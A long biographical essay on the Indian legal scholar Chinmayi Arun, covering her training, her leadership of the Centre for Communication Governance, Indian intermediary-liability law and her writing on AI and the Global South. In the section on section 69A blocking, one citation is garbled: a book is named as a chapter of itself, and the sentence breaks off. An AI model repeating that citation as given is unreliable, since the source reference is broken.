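# Chinmayi Arun: a professional biography, from National Law University Delhi to Yale's Information Society Project

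## Legal education and first posts in India

Chinmayi Arun is an Indian legal scholar who writes about technology companies, online speech and artificial intelligence. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, she is executive director of the Information Society Project (ISP), Yale Law School's centre on law and information technology, and a research scholar in law at Yale, where she has taught AI Law and Policy. She is also a member of the Scholars Council at Data & Society, a New York research institute.

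Before taking her later degrees at Yale, Arun trained as a lawyer in India and London, worked in commercial practice and taught at two Indian law schools. She began teaching in 2010, shortly after India rewrote its law on liability for what people write online, and much of what she published in the next few years was about that law.

### NALSAR and the five-year degree

Arun earned a B.A. LL.B. at NALSAR University of Law in Hyderabad. NALSAR (National Academy of Legal Studies and Research) is one of India's national law universities, which are public institutions that mainly teach law. State legislatures created each of them by a separate statute, beginning with the one in Bangalore in the 1980s. NALSAR dates from 1998.

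The older route into the Indian legal profession, which still exists, is a degree in another subject followed by a three-year LL.B. The national law universities instead admit students straight from school, by competitive examination, for a five-year course leading to both an arts degree and a law degree. Students take economics, history and political science alongside contract and constitutional law. Some of the universities add a specialism near the end. A graduate of the Jodhpur university told SCC Online, a legal publisher's website, that they took honours in intellectual property in their fourth and fifth years and then joined a corporate law firm's intellectual property team. The graduate also thought the university's name carried weight in the profession.

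Only an online encyclopedia gives dates for Arun's degrees, placing her graduation from NALSAR in 2006 and her master's in 2008–09. University and institute biographies list both degrees without years. If 2006 is right, she would have started at NALSAR in about 2001.

### From practice to the classroom

Arun then worked for Ernst & Young, the accounting and consulting firm, and for AZB & Partners, a corporate law firm, in Mumbai, according to the fullest account, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Chinmayi Arun*, a profile from her time in Delhi. The profile does not give her role at either firm, or the years. She could have held both jobs in the two years between her degrees, though one could also have come after London. Almost the same wording appears in ITU's *Chinmayi Arun*, on the site of the United Nations telecommunications agency, and in CopyrightX's *Chinmayi Arun*, on the site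 of a copyright course at Harvard Law School, so the three pages amount to a single account, presumably one that she supplied.

Arun took her master's degree, an LL.M., at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE), where she studied regulatory theory and new media regulation. Regulatory theory is the study of how governments, companies and professional bodies steer people's behaviour, whether through statutes, licences, prices or product design. While there, she won the school's Bernard Levin Award for Student Journalism. HuffPost's *The Bernard Levin Award for Journalism 2012* describes Levin as a newspaper columnist and former LSE student.

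Arun was on the faculty of two Indian law schools from 2010 to 2018, according to Just Security's *Chinmayi Arun*. She started at the West Bengal National University of Juridical Sciences (NUJS), a national law university in Kolkata. According to the Hebrew University profile, she introduced courses there on regulatory theory and communication regulation, which closely matched the two subjects she had studied in London. None of the biographies explains why she left practice for teaching.

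She was teaching very new law. Parliament had amended the Information Technology Act, India's main statute on computers and the internet, in 2008, and the government issued detailed rules under it in April 2011, about a year after she started teaching.

### Intermediaries, safe harbour and the two sections

The amended Act defines an intermediary broadly. According to the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, the term covers anyone who receives, stores or transmits a message on behalf of another person, or who provides a service with respect to that message. This includes internet providers, social networks and cybercafés. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* also lists search engines and online marketplaces.

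The law can fairly hold a newspaper responsible for the letters it prints, because an editor can read each one first. An intermediary such as a social network cannot read every post before it appears, and if it were liable in the same way, it would have to vet everything or close. The usual solution is a safe harbour, a rule that protects an intermediary from liability for its users' content if it meets set conditions. According to a report from the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG), the Delhi research centre that Arun later founded, this protection has allowed companies to host billions of pieces of user content.

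India's safe harbour is section 79 of the Act. Shora (2013), writing for the Asia Internet Coalition, an industry group with a stake in the matter, described it in *IT Rules vis-à-vis International Standards* as the provision under which companies like Facebook and Google can claim exemption from prosecution or liability. Under the 2008 version, whatever other laws provide, an intermediary is not liable for third-party information that it hosts or makes available if it meets certain conditions. It must either do no more than provide access to a system that transmits or stores other people's material, or refrain from starting the transmission, choosing who receives it, or selecting or altering the contents. In both cases it must also exercise due diligence and follow the government's guidelines. An intermediary loses the protection if it conspires in the unlawful act or induces it, or if it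 fails to remove unlawful material quickly after it gains "actual knowledge" of the material or the government notifies it.

Lawyers call this last arrangement notice and takedown. Dara (2012), in *Intermediary Liability in India*, dated India's adoption of it to the 2008 amendment. The rules of 11 April 2011 then set out how companies should handle the notices. A company had to publish terms of use that told users what they could not post, and it had to remove offending material within 36 hours of being told about it. *New Internet Rules*, a post on the Indian law blog Law and Other Things, stressed in the rules' defence that a company was liable only if it knowingly hosted illegal material. The government replaced the rules in 2021, but the new ones also centre on section 79 (Internet Society, *Strengthening the Internet*, 2021).

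Section 66A, added by the same amendment, applied to the speaker. It made it a crime to send, by computer or phone, information that was "grossly offensive" or had "menacing character". It also banned persistently sending information one knew to be false in order to cause annoyance, inconvenience, insult or ill will, among other things, and sending email that would annoy the recipient or mislead them about its origin. The maximum penalty was three years in prison and a fine. The Act did not define "grossly offensive" or "menacing", and it is hard to see how anyone could have known in advance whether a rude remark was illegal. Tanvi Apte, writing in 2019 for Tech Law Forum @ NALSAR, a blog at Arun's old university, thought that in practice the words meant criticism of political parties. The Supreme Court struck down the section in *Shreya Singhal v Union of India* in 2015.

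### One defamatory comment

Suppose that in 2012 a reader posts a comment under a story on a local news website, falsely accusing a named builder of bribing an official.

The builder can sue the reader for damages. He can also start a criminal case, because defamation was an offence under the Indian Penal Code, punishable by up to two years in prison. Section 79 does not protect the reader, who wrote the words rather than merely carrying them. It is hard to establish how often people in the builder's position bring criminal cases. The Internet Democracy Project's *Criminalising dissent* indexed criminal cases over online speech in India and found many for defamation, but cautioned that these often involve powerful parties and so reach the newspapers more easily.

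The builder could act faster under section 66A than through criminal defamation. Police needed a warrant to arrest someone in an ordinary criminal defamation case, but not under section 66A, because the offence carried up to three years in prison. They also did not need to show that the accusation was false. A police officer might still find a true accusation grossly offensive if it used foul language, and a friend who forwarded the comment had also "sent" it.

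The website is in a much stronger legal position than the reader. It is protected until the builder complains, provided its staff did not write, select or edit the comment. It keeps its safe harbour if it deletes the comment within 36 hours of his complaint. If it refuses, it loses that protection, but the builder must still prove that the site published something defamatory, and the site can still defend itself on the merits. The reader's broadband provider is also an intermediary and has the same protection for carrying the data.

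The website's liability without its legal protection is uncertain. India has no statute on online defamation, and Dixit (2021) found that its courts have had to borrow from United Kingdom law to decide when a host is liable. British hosts, however, also have statutory immunities written for defamation. Dixit considers it unfair to import the liability without these immunities and wants a statute that limits the grounds for suing an intermediary. Section 79 partly addresses this objection, but its protection is not specific to defamation and applies only when its conditions are met.

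The scheme is weakest when the complaint arrives. Deleting the comment does the website almost no harm, while keeping it may lead to a trial, so a prudent manager will delete it whether or not the builder has a good case, and without a judge having reviewed it. Some evidence suggests that companies did behave this way. Researchers at the Centre for Internet and Society, a non-profit research organisation in Bangalore, sent takedown notices to e-commerce, hosting and news sites. The Centre's Sunil Abraham described most of the recipients as "very risk averse", in remarks reprinted in its *June 2012 Bulletin* (2012).

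The state has a further power that matters little to the builder but a good deal to the companies. Under section 69A of the Act the government can order them to block content, on grounds such as national security and public order. Defamation is not one of the grounds. *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation*, a chapter on India in *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation* (2025)

The paper treats this power as one of the government's strongest sources of leverage over the platforms, along with its ability to make their employees in India personally liable.

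### The move to Delhi

Arun had left Kolkata by June 2012. That month's bulletin from the Centre for Internet and Society described her as a former assistant professor at NUJS and a new fellow of the Centre, working on privacy, free speech and access to information. By 15 December, when *The Hindu* published an article of hers, she was also an assistant professor at National Law University, Delhi. She must have joined the university in those six months, before CCG was founded there in 2013.

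Arun wrote the *Hindu* article after attending a conference where governments argued over whether the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets common rules for telephone networks, should have more say over the internet. Supporters hoped to reduce the influence of the United States and its companies, while opponents feared censorship and surveillance. Arun (2012) took both concerns seriously, then applied what reads like a regulatory theorist's test. She accepted that markets need some regulation and thought the real question was how to regulate them. She argued that anyone proposing an intervention should have a clear objective, estimate its effects, and compare it with other ways of reaching the same goal. She thought the ITU's supporters failed this test because they had not shown that it was the best body for the job rather than just the most readily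 available. The final text expressly excluded internet content, and she noted that it had met many of the objectors' early concerns.

In 2012 she also observed in passing that what people do and say online often depends on the policies of Google, Yahoo, Twitter and Facebook. She saw this private power mainly as a limit on what governments can impose.

Two months later, Arun (2013) turned to Indian speech law in *Freedom of Expression Gagged*. The paper discussed the "heckler's veto", the American scholar Harry Kalven's term for police silencing a speaker because offended listeners might riot, which lets the listeners decide who may speak. Her examples included the Tamil Nadu government's ban on the film *Vishwaroopam* and the case of Shaheen Dhada, whom police in the town of Palghar arrested over a Facebook post. Before the arrest, friends had urged Dhada to apologise and strangers had slapped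 her.

Arun based her legal argument on the history of two terms in India's Constitution, "public order" and "reasonable". Public order was not at first among the grounds for restricting speech. Parliament added it after the Supreme Court struck down pre-censorship in 1950, but also required that any restriction be "reasonable", and Arun wanted judges to enforce that requirement. In 1961 the Supreme Court accepted that the state may act in advance to keep order, but in 1989 it held that the state cannot plead its inability to control a hostile audience. Arun preferred the 1989 ruling, and pointed with approval to Britain, where the courts had come to allow restrictions only when they feared immediate violence. Finally, she criticised Parliament for copying the faults of outdated law into new statutes such as the Information Technology Act.

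## Founding and leading the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi

National Law University Delhi set up CCG in 2013, and Arun ran it for roughly its first five years. CCG was meant to make Indian law schools take communication law more seriously and to give policymakers academic help, according to an early statement of purpose reproduced in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Centre For Communication Governance at NLU Delhi*. CCG's founders thought India had too little material, and too few people with the right training, for its law to keep up with technology. The university's own account, *Centre for Communication Governance at NLU Delhi*, now uses "information law" instead of "communication law", which fits the centre's later work on data protection and cybersecurity.

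Sources give Arun different titles, mostly because they date from different times. She signed a newspaper article as research director on 3 January 2014. She still had that title in an ITU profile, which dates from 2015 or later because it mentions a report for 2015. She was executive director by the time of an interview on Magzter, a digital newsstand, about the Supreme Court's August 2017 ruling that privacy is a fundamental right. "Founder director", in a Global Network Initiative biography, and "founding executive director", in a 2023 CCG notice, describe her role in hindsight.

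CCG began with public events. On 9 September 2013 it held a panel in Delhi on whether defamation should remain a crime, with the information and broadcasting minister as keynote speaker, according to an announcement on Law and Other Things. The following March it held another on intermediary liability with the Global Network Initiative, in which technology companies and human rights groups work together on free expression and privacy. Newslaundry's *The Take Down Of Free Speech Online* (2014) reported that the discussion covered an experiment by the Centre for Internet and Society, in which six of the seven companies that received frivolous takedown notices removed more than they needed to.

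During these years Arun also sat on the advisory group that the Indian government formed for the India Internet Governance Forum, the national counterpart of a United Nations forum on internet policy. The "multi-stakeholder" group drew members from both inside and outside government. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem lists her membership but gives no dates.

### Teaching material and country reports

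The same profile credits Arun with designing CCG's online teaching resource. She introduced the project at the Centre for Internet and Society's *Workshop on Media Law & Policy Curriculum Development*, where participants then worked through a draft syllabus that ran from sedition, contempt of court and obscenity to media ownership, public broadcasting and the internet. The finished resource, which CCG built with a media law programme at Oxford, is largely a set of annotated reading lists. CCG's *Intermediaries and Blocking Speech*, for example, lists Dara's Indian study of takedowns alongside *Reno v. ACLU*, a 1997 United States Supreme Court decision against an overbroad restriction on speech. CCG kept adding to the resource after Arun left, and some entries date from 2020.

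Arun was also the lead author of the India chapters in the 2014 and 2015 editions of *Freedom on the Net*, an annual country-by-country assessment of internet freedom by the American non-profit Freedom House. She was also lead author of the India report for a Harvard-led comparative study of online intermediaries by the Global Network of Centers, a group of academic institutes. *Governance of Online Intermediaries* (Gasser and Schulz, 2015) drew the national studies together in February 2015. CCG's best-known claim of influence is based on the India report.

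### The consultation on media law

The Law Commission of India gives the government non-binding advice on legal reform. In May 2014 it published a consultation paper on the media, with 27 questions on topics including privacy, defamation, opinion polls and "paid news" (paid coverage presented as reporting). A two-day conference followed in September. The university says that CCG helped to organise it and that CCG staff were consultants to the Commission on media law, hate speech and electoral reform. Arun was herself a consultant. The conference programme, the Law Commission of India's *National Consultation on Media Law* (2014), lists the university rather than CCG as co-organiser and does not include her among the speakers, so she presumably helped with the preparation.

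The responses included opinions on the two sections of the Information Technology Act that Arun had been writing about. According to the Law Commission of India's summary, *National Consultation on Media Laws* (2014), respondents agreed that section 66A, on offensive messages, was unsatisfactory as it stood. Everyone who addressed intermediary liability wanted reform. Some proposed that takedown requests should come with a court order, and that users should be able to have wrongly deleted material restored.

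Journalists were less impressed. Pande (2014), in *A Public Meet On Media Law*, found that only one prominent owner or editor had come. Disha Kene, who had travelled from Nashik to describe how the media treated transgender people, told Pande that she could not understand the language used for most of the event. The Caravan's *On The Law Commission Consultation* (2014) more broadly criticised the Commission for asking mostly how to regulate the press and explicitly seeking ideas for protecting journalists only on defamation and contempt of court. The Commission chose the questions, but the university shares responsibility for how the event went.

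### Gatekeeper liability and free speech

Gatekeeper liability makes people liable for wrongs they did not commit but could have prevented. For example, a law might fine a bar for serving a customer who then drives home drunk. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, draws on the American legal scholar Reinier Kraakman for the idea. Governments like it because the gatekeeper is usually easier to find than the wrongdoer, especially online, where the wrongdoer may be anonymous.

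Arun applied the idea to India in *Gatekeeper Liability and Article 19(1)(a) of the Constitution of India*, a 2014 article in the law review of NUJS, where she had first taught. Article 19(1)(a) guarantees citizens freedom of speech and expression, and Article 19(2) lists the grounds on which the state may reasonably restrict it. On the summary in the Centre for Communication Governance's *Literature from the Indian context*, her argument runs roughly as follows:

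1. Freedom of expression includes access to information and its free flow, as well as the right to speak.
2. Information gatekeepers have a large influence on whether information circulates.
3. The rules on gatekeepers' liability affect what they let through, so the rules can turn them into censors.
4. Censorship through gatekeepers is opaque and "leaves little room for accountability".
5. The law should therefore not set liability in a way that allows gatekeepers to be used like this.

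The argument depends heavily on the claim about access. If readers have a constitutional interest in a comment, and a company deletes it because of a statute, then the statute itself needs justifying, even though the deletion can look like a private matter between the company and its user. Arun had some authority for treating readers' interest as constitutional. The Law Commission of India noted in its consultation paper that the Supreme Court treats the public's right to know as part of freedom of speech. The takedown experiment supports the third premise, though its sample of seven companies is small. On accountability, a publisher whose book the government bans can at least challenge the order in court, but when a nervous website manager deletes a comment, there is no order to challenge.

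The main objection is that a platform with no liability has little reason to deal with real harm, because moderation costs money and abuse mostly hurts other people. The Law Commission's paper gave an Indian example from August 2012, when false rumours online led migrants from the north-east to flee. Tech Law Forum's *Role of Intermediaries in Countering Online Abuse* discussed a woman who was harassed on Twitter while the company did nothing to stop it. In a leaked memo that year, Twitter's chief executive took personal responsibility for failing to deal with abuse.

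CCG's summary contains no direct reply from Arun, but her conclusion is narrower than the one the objection addresses. She opposed liability that produces secret and unaccountable censorship, and a rule that punished a platform for defying a court would not produce such censorship. This is a fairly good answer for defamation, where a few weeks' delay is usually tolerable, but a much weaker one for a rumour that could start a riot the same afternoon.

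### Surveillance and hate speech

Arun's other main paper of 2014, *Paper-Thin Safeguards and Mass Surveillance in India*, distinguished targeted surveillance, which begins with a suspect, from mass surveillance, in which the state collects communications in bulk and searches them for keywords to find suspects. India's safeguards dated from a 1990s telephone-tapping case, in which the Supreme Court held that privacy covers telephone calls but that it could not require a judge's prior approval without a statute. The court relied instead on record-keeping and review by senior officials. Nobody outside the executive checked the requests, and the people under surveillance might never find out.

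Arun thought this inadequate even when officials monitored one suspect at a time. She pointed to Gujarat, where the state government had illegally put a young woman under surveillance. The planned Central Monitoring System would make things worse, because officials could intercept calls without going through the telephone company. Nobody outside government could then ask for the paperwork or notice a jump in the number of requests.

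Of the two 2014 papers, the gatekeeper article presents private companies as a danger to speech, while the surveillance paper presents them as one of the few remaining checks on the state. The positions are compatible because in both papers Arun objected to decisions that no independent body reviews. Her complaint about surveillance still applies in large part. The 2017 privacy ruling strengthened the underlying right, and India now has a data protection act, but *India's surveillance landscape after the DPDPA*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, still calls for review by judges or independent regulators.

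In December 2016 the Berkman Klein Center published *Preliminary Findings on Online Hate Speech and the Law in India*, a briefing paper by Arun and Nakul Nayak. They noted that Indian law does not use the phrase "hate speech", though various statutes each cover some of what people mean by it. They concentrated on speech that might incite violence and found that the existing laws had deterred legitimate speech. They also looked at ways the state could respond to dangerous speech without prosecution, which bears on the objection about harm.

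CCG then published a full report on hate speech law. Arun's announcement, *Hate Speech Law in India (detailed report)*, described a survey of statutes and case law on subjects ranging from book bans to internet shutdowns. The Law Commission of India's *Hate Speech* (2017) ended with a draft bill to amend the criminal law. CCG staff had advised the Commission on the subject, but the bill was the Commission's own.

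### *Shreya Singhal* and CCG's part in it

According to the university, lawyers in *Shreya Singhal* submitted CCG's India report on intermediaries to the Supreme Court and referred to it extensively. The university also makes the larger claim that CCG "assisted in the landmark judgment."

In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, decided on 24 March 2015, two judges of the Supreme Court of India struck down section 66A because the offence was too vague and reached far beyond the grounds for restriction in Article 19(2). They upheld the government's power to block content under section 69A, and kept the safe harbour in section 79 but read it more narrowly. According to the Indian law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2015), an intermediary now has to remove material only on an order from a court or a government agency, and not on its own assessment of a complaint. The builder in the earlier example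 would have to go to court before the website had to do anything. Keller, in *Filtering out free speech*, called the case one of the defining rulings of modern internet law.

The ruling on section 79 is close to what Arun wanted, since it stops the law from making companies act as judges. It does less to address secrecy. A government agency can still order a removal without a judge, and respondents to the Law Commission had already complained that the blocking rules required confidentiality.

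It is much harder to say whether CCG's report affected the result. The judges justified their reading of section 79 on practical grounds, saying that companies like Google and Facebook could not be expected to sort the legitimate requests from millions of others. They added that they had been told other countries, Argentina above all, were coming to the same view, but did not say who had told them. Several respondents to the Law Commission had also asked for court orders to be required six months earlier, so the idea was hardly CCG's alone. The university's statement about the lawyers may well be accurate, which would mean that the report was part of the argument, but it does not show that the report changed the judges' minds.

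### Differential pricing and other claims

Differential pricing means charging customers different rates for data depending on what they use it for. A mobile operator might let subscribers use one messaging service free while charging them to use its rivals. Facebook's Free Basics similarly offered Indians free access to a selection of websites. Supporters said some internet access was better than none for people who could not afford more. Opponents, who wanted "net neutrality", or equal treatment of all traffic, replied that the operator and its partners would decide which services succeeded.

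The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) sided with the opponents in February 2016 and prohibited operators from varying the price of data according to its content. According to the university, these regulations use language from CCG's submission. Any borrowing is more likely to be in TRAI's long explanatory memorandum than in the central rule, a plain sentence that almost any opponent of differential pricing could have drafted. The university does not quote the words or say where they appear, though doing so would easily prove the claim. Even if the claim is right, CCG was one of many contributors to the debate. Freedom House linked the decision to effective digital campaigning.

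CCG also assisted legal teams in two cases, though the university does not mention the outcomes. One challenged criminal defamation, and the other challenged a Gujarat government order to shut down internet access. In 2016 the Supreme Court upheld the defamation law and dismissed a petition against shutdowns.

The university also lists the World Conference on International Telecommunications among the international processes in which CCG took part, but that conference met in December 2012, before CCG existed. According to the Hebrew University profile, Arun supported the Indian government's delegation there, so the university seems to have credited the centre with its founder's earlier work.

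### Funding

The university names six funders: India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, the US-based MacArthur and Hewlett foundations, Germany's Friedrich Naumann Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the United Nations Development Programme. It does not give amounts or years, so the list does not show who paid for CCG's work under Arun.

Two of the grants can be tied to particular work. Omidyar Network India's *National Law University Delhi* describes funding for a privacy programme to summarise judgments from India and other English-speaking jurisdictions. CCG published a book on privacy and the Indian Supreme Court in 2020, so at least some of this work probably appeared after Arun had left. The Naumann foundation supported a later report on intermediaries, for which CCG thanked other staff. The ministry's place on the list is notable because it is also responsible for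 the rules on intermediaries, and CCG has submitted comments on its drafts. The university does not say how it manages that relationship.

### Departure and return

Arun left CCG gradually. In 2017 she began a fellowship at Harvard while still executive director of CCG, and that year the Internet Governance Forum listed her under CCG as co-proposer of a session on hate and religion online. Her time on the faculty ended in 2018, the best available date for her leaving the centre. The policy submissions and articles that the university now lists for CCG date mostly from 2019 and 2020 and are by staff who stayed or joined later.

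It is unclear who immediately succeeded Arun at the Centre for Communication Governance. The university now lists Daniel Mathew as faculty director and Jhalak Kakkar as executive director. Kakkar leads research on data governance, platform regulation and artificial intelligence, among other subjects, according to the centre's page *Jhalak M. Kakkar*.

Kakkar was already executive director when CCG celebrated its tenth anniversary on 15 December 2023. The Centre for Communication Governance's *Expert Discussion with Dr. Usha Ramanathan* (2023) records that Arun returned as a special guest and held a public conversation with her. They spoke at the India Habitat Centre, where the Law Commission's media law conference had taken place nine years earlier.

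## Fellowships at Harvard and Yale, and work for the United Nations

Arun's connection with Harvard began while she was running CCG. The Berkman Klein Center listed her as a returning faculty associate for 2016–17, so she must have joined by the year before. It listed her among its returning fellows for 2017–18. The Global Network Initiative dates the fellowship to 2017–2019 and describes her as an affiliate afterwards.

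Fellows pursue their own projects, mostly in Cambridge, Massachusetts, alongside Harvard's staff and students. Faculty associates and affiliates take part from institutions around the world. The new fellows of 2017–18 included a Taiwanese prosecutor studying digital evidence, a journalist from *Wired* and a cryptographer. According to the Berkman Klein Center, its co-founder Jonathan Zittrain said the next year's group came from many disciplines "and sometimes no discipline at all". The announcements describe only newcomers' projects, so they do not include Arun's plans.

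At first, her publications were mostly about India. The Berkman Klein Center lists her October 2018 article on a draft data protection bill that would have required companies to store Indian users' data in India. In January 2019 she attacked proposed changes to the country's internet law as a threat to free expression and privacy. She had also begun to speak about AI, in a January 2017 video on what its unchecked development could do to civil liberties in Asia.

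### Yale and the United Nations

Arun was a fellow of the ISP at Yale by October 2019, when she signed an article as one, and later biographies call her a resident fellow. She also earned an LL.M. and a J.S.D. (Doctor of the Science of Law) at Yale Law School, the latter being the school's research doctorate for people who hold law degrees. She already had a master's from London, so the second LL.M. was probably a step towards the doctorate. Her published biographies do not give the dates of either degree or the subject of her doctoral research.

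Her post at the United Nations is equally hard to date. According to her Data & Society profile, she was a human rights officer on a temporary appointment and worked on privacy, online speech and AI. The profile does not give the office or the years. Two biographies from her time as a resident fellow list her other work for the UN but not this post, which is weak evidence that it came later.

Arun joined the Global Network Initiative in 2018, and Just Security describes her as an alternate member of its board. She also sat on UNESCO India's Media Freedom Advisory Group and on an advisory group at UN Global Pulse, the UN's initiative on data and AI. Just Security calls the UN Global Pulse group the Data Privacy Advisory Group, while the Global Network Initiative calls it the Advisory Group on the Governance of Data and AI. These are probably two names for the same group, whose remit grew.

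### "Countless Souths"

Arun's main work on AI from this period is a chapter she drafted in June 2019 for *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. In *AI and the Global South*, Arun (2019) asked how AI affects the South and what "South" should mean. The term once referred to countries that shared a colonial past and certain development goals, roughly as "Third World" had. Scholars later widened it to include different kinds of marginal and disenfranchised people. Arun adopted this wider sense and wrote that there are many Souths.

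The change matters because it divides people within the same country. A software billionaire in Bangalore and a labourer who depends on food rations both live in the geographic South, but only the labourer belongs to the South in Arun's sense. A refugee in Germany also belongs to it. According to Heath's (2020) summary of the chapter for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Arun wanted to separate elites from everyone else because she thought political and business leaders in many Southern countries care more about protecting markets than citizens. These leaders hire mainly Western companies to run public services, and the companies can then collect people's data with little supervision.

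She illustrated the definition with four cases, each with a different relationship between the people who control a technology and the people it harms.

In Myanmar, Facebook played a part in the genocide of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Arun treated this as a case of technology designed in the North doing great damage when exported. Aadhaar, India's biometric identity database, was instead largely the work of a local elite. She noted the software billionaire Nandan Nilekani's role in creating it, and objected that it had shut people out of welfare and helped the authorities track undocumented migrant workers for deportation.

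Her European example was the collection of refugees' biometric data, including by humanitarian agencies. She accepted that the agencies might mean well, but thought the practice often left refugees with less control over their lives and in more danger. China's sale of surveillance technology to Ethiopia and Zimbabwe resembled the Myanmar case, except that the exporter was a Southern country. Political elites in the buying countries could use the technology to control the population.

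The cases are good support for the plural definition, because only Myanmar fits the familiar picture of a rich country's product harming a poor country's people. They are less persuasive about AI. Aadhaar is mainly a database, and much of the harm in these cases comes from collecting data about people who cannot refuse, which a government could do without machine learning.

### Why human rights law?

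Arun feared discrimination, exclusion and bad design, among other harms, and thought they were worse where people had no institution to turn to. She proposed an approach based on human rights and local context, although she also observed that some vulnerable populations have no access to human rights law.

In her view, the law provides a minimum standard that any debate about innovation has to respect. It also has an advantage over national law for someone whose own government runs the offending database. Context determines how a system might fall below the standard. Suppose a welfare office starts requiring a fingerprint scan before it hands out rations. The right to social security is the same in every village, but whether the scanner violates it may depend on whether the connection is reliable and whether a clerk can override a failed match, which an engineer in California is unlikely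 to know.

According to Heath's account of the chapter, one way to uncover such facts is to require governments and companies to assess the effect on human rights and consult the public, both while designing and deploying a new system and before taking an existing one into a new market. Under such a rule, a company entering Myanmar would have had to ask in advance who might use its product against whom.

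The proposal's weak point is enforcement, because governments would have to impose this duty, and in three of Arun's four cases a government is doing at least some of the harm. A required assessment will not deter an official who wants cameras to watch the opposition. The proposal would probably work best on foreign companies that care about their reputation, and worst on states that deliberately buy surveillance equipment.

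### The dispute over the term

Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025), in *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, asked people who work on AI ethics what they mean by "Global South" and what they think is wrong with the term. The two Stanford researchers contacted 60 people and interviewed 20, ten women and ten men based in ten countries, for 30 to 60 minutes each. They also read what the interviewees had published online in English. Eighteen had used the term at least once, only two of them in an openly critical way.

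The interviewees still had many complaints about the term. Some said it lumps together countries with very different power. One pointed out that China and India can bargain in a way that Ghana and Zimbabwe cannot. Others heard it as a polite word for backward. An Ethiopian researcher described a panel where the moderator kept asking him about AI regulation "in Africa", as though more than 50 countries had a single policy.

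A Brazilian interviewee thought the term implied that people cannot use technology properly. He said that when police using facial recognition at a New Year celebration in Copacabana made unlawful arrests, the media blamed Brazilian incompetence rather than the technology or the decision to use it. Several interviewees also objected to the portrayal of poorer countries as markets for American products.

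They kept using the term largely because reviewers and funders expect it. A Latin American researcher said it makes little sense in her talks in Spanish, but she needs it in papers for readers trained in the North.

The sample is small and unusual. All 20 participants spoke English, 15 had doctorates, and the researchers found some through their own contacts. The interviews show that specialists have these objections and explain them well, but cannot show how widespread the objections are.

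Radiya-Dixit and Christin cite Arun's chapter for its account of the different forms exploitation takes, and count it among the earlier critiques that their interviews support. Her plural definition may still have the problems they found.

It deals well with differences of power between and within countries. One interviewee, a Black Brazilian, said that Black Brazilians are closer in experience to lower castes in India than to the white elite of São Paulo, which is very close to Arun's point. Her Chinese and Indian cases also show that harmful technology does not flow only from North to South.

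The plural "Souths" deals less well with differences between the people it groups together. The scholars Stefania Milan and Emiliano Treré, who also use the plural, concede that it can create false equivalences of its own. An asylum seeker in Europe and an Indian citizen who cannot collect a ration need different legal remedies. Arun partly makes up for this by saying in each case who is exploiting whom, but the shared label then adds little to those descriptions.

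The charge of backwardness is harder to judge. Arun wrote that Southern countries have fewer resources and institutions to protect marginalised people's rights. Her claim concerns institutions rather than anyone's abilities, and it is surely true of some places. As a generalisation, it does not fit India neatly, because India's Supreme Court had struck down section 66A and recognised a right to privacy before she wrote the chapter.

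A careful definition also cannot control how other people understand a word, and most of the complaints were about how others use it. Arun uses the singular "Global South" in her own title. Her later profile at Data & Society uses "Majority World", which a few interviewees preferred. A South African interviewee was unimpressed, saying that the people who use such terms mostly work in the North and that she did not often see them on her side of the world.

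### WhatsApp and the lynchings

Facebook is one of the chapter's four examples, but Arun was increasingly writing about the company's products. In February 2019 she published an article in the Indian journal *Economic and Political Weekly* about rumours that had spread on WhatsApp, a messaging service owned by Facebook, before mobs killed people.

According to the Berkman Klein Center's *WhatsApp rumours and lynchings* (2019), she distinguished disinformation from incitement to violence and argued that the rumours behind the lynchings were better treated as incitement. The distinction matters legally in India because Article 19(2) allows restrictions on speech for incitement to an offence, but not for falsehood alone. It also affects who should respond. Correcting false information or slowing its spread is mainly a job for WhatsApp, while incitement requires the police to find the people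 stirring up the mob and protect those it threatens.

This partly filled a gap in her 2014 article on gatekeepers about dangerous rumours. She could now say what kind of rumour justified quick state action without giving the state power over every false message. She also examined whether the changes WhatsApp had made under public and government pressure were likely to stop the killings.

An LSE report on the same violence gives some support to her emphasis, since the public discussion it describes put little blame on the killers. The researchers found that when the rumour had nothing to do with cows, people treated WhatsApp and its parent company as a cause of the killing, not just a tool. When mobs accused the victim of smuggling cattle or possessing beef, attention shifted from the lynching to the alleged smuggling.

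### Facebook's Oversight Board

In 2019 Facebook was setting up an Oversight Board, a body of outsiders who would review its decisions about what users may post. That October, Arun and Agustina Del Campo, who directs a centre on freedom of expression at the Universidad de Palermo, welcomed the Board in the Indian news site Scroll as a start towards accountability, but said it would do nothing for Kashmiris. They expected it to help with some of Facebook's own censorship. They worried, however, that Facebook would remove lawful political speech because it had misread Indian law or wanted to please the Indian government, and that the Board would have no power to review those removals.

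The Board's charter gives them good grounds. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the Board will not take a case if its decision could lead to criminal liability or regulatory sanctions. The clause applies only "in limited circumstances", and on a strict reading it should not cover a post that Indian law permits. But somebody has to decide whether the law permits the post before the Board can accept the case. If Facebook's lawyers have already decided, wrongly or out of caution, that it does not, the user cannot take the case to the Board.

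Arun held that a company's duty goes beyond obeying the law. In *The New York Times* in February 2021, as the Berkman Klein Center quoted her, she called it "a cop-out" for companies to say they have no choice when they know that a law interferes with human freedom. She did not address in that passage the harder problem of what companies should do if the government then threatens to arrest their staff.

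Arun (2020), in *The Facebook Oversight Board*, was more hopeful about the Board as an institution. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, had likened it to a supreme court. She replied that it was a self-regulatory body, not a public institution, though perhaps the most interesting development of its kind since the Global Network Initiative in 2008 and Google's first transparency reports in 2010. She had belonged to the Global Network Initiative for two years by then, so she was not entirely impartial in making this comparison. The Board interested her because it would have to seek legitimacy among people around the world with different beliefs.

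In *The Republic of Facebook*, published in Just Security, David Kaye praised Arun's description of companies having to regulate themselves. But he asked why private companies should make and oversee such decisions at all, and where democratic governments were.

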